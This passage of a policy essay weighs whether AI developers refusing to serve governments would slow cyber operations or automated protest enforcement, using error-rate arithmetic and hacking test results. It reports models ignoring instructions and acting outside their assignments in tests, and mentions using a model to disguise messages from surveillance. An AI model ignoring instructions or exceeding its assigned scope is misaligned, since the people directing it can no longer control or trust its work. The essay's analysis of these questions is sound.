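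So refusal should be most effective when a government wants to attack a well-defended target with a model that only one or two companies have. Yet American developers have been fairly willing to help their own government with cyber operations. Anthropic wanted to keep supporting them, and the National Security Agency reportedly got Mythos despite the ban on Claude. Restrictions on the best hacking models have mainly limited the public and other countries, so they provide little evidence of how the Pentagon would cope if every company with such a model turned it down.

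### Automated enforcement

Developers' refusals look least effective against domestic surveillance, because open models can probably sort posts well enough at low cost. Acting on the results may require a much better model. A government that wanted to enforce a protest ban against millions of people would today need thousands of officials to check leads, build cases, find people and decide on penalties. Some of those officials might refuse or talk to reporters. Replacing them would require a model that could handle whole cases with little supervision.

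Small differences in reliability add up over a long case. Suppose each case has 20 steps and the errors are independent. In a million cases, a model that gets 99% of steps right makes at least one mistake in about 182,000, while one that gets 99.9% right does so in about 20,000. The government would need officials to find and correct those mistakes, which defeats part of the purpose of automating the work.

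The hacking tests give some reason to doubt that open models are reliable enough. Kimi K3 usually failed to finish "The Last Ones", and GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's separate tests, according to AsiaOne. In A Security's test, DeepSeek reported findings outside its assignment on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. Police work differs from hacking, but an enforcement system would also have to follow instructions through many steps.

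A government that wants to frighten people away from protests might not care about the mistakes, because wrongly fining 182,000 people could do that almost as well as fining the right ones. A government therefore needs a frontier model most if it has to defend its decisions in court or can't risk angering so many innocent people.

People who try to avoid detection would also make the task harder. Protest organisers can leave their phones at home, pay in cash or use a model to disguise their messages as small talk. The agency would then need to keep improving its model to keep up with them, but it could still use an ordinary model on everyone who wasn't hiding.

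For that larger group, automated enforcement still requires a fixed level of capability, but a higher one. If open models stay six or seven months behind the frontier, a refusal by every frontier developer would delay such a system by about that long, plus any extra time needed to approve the substitute.
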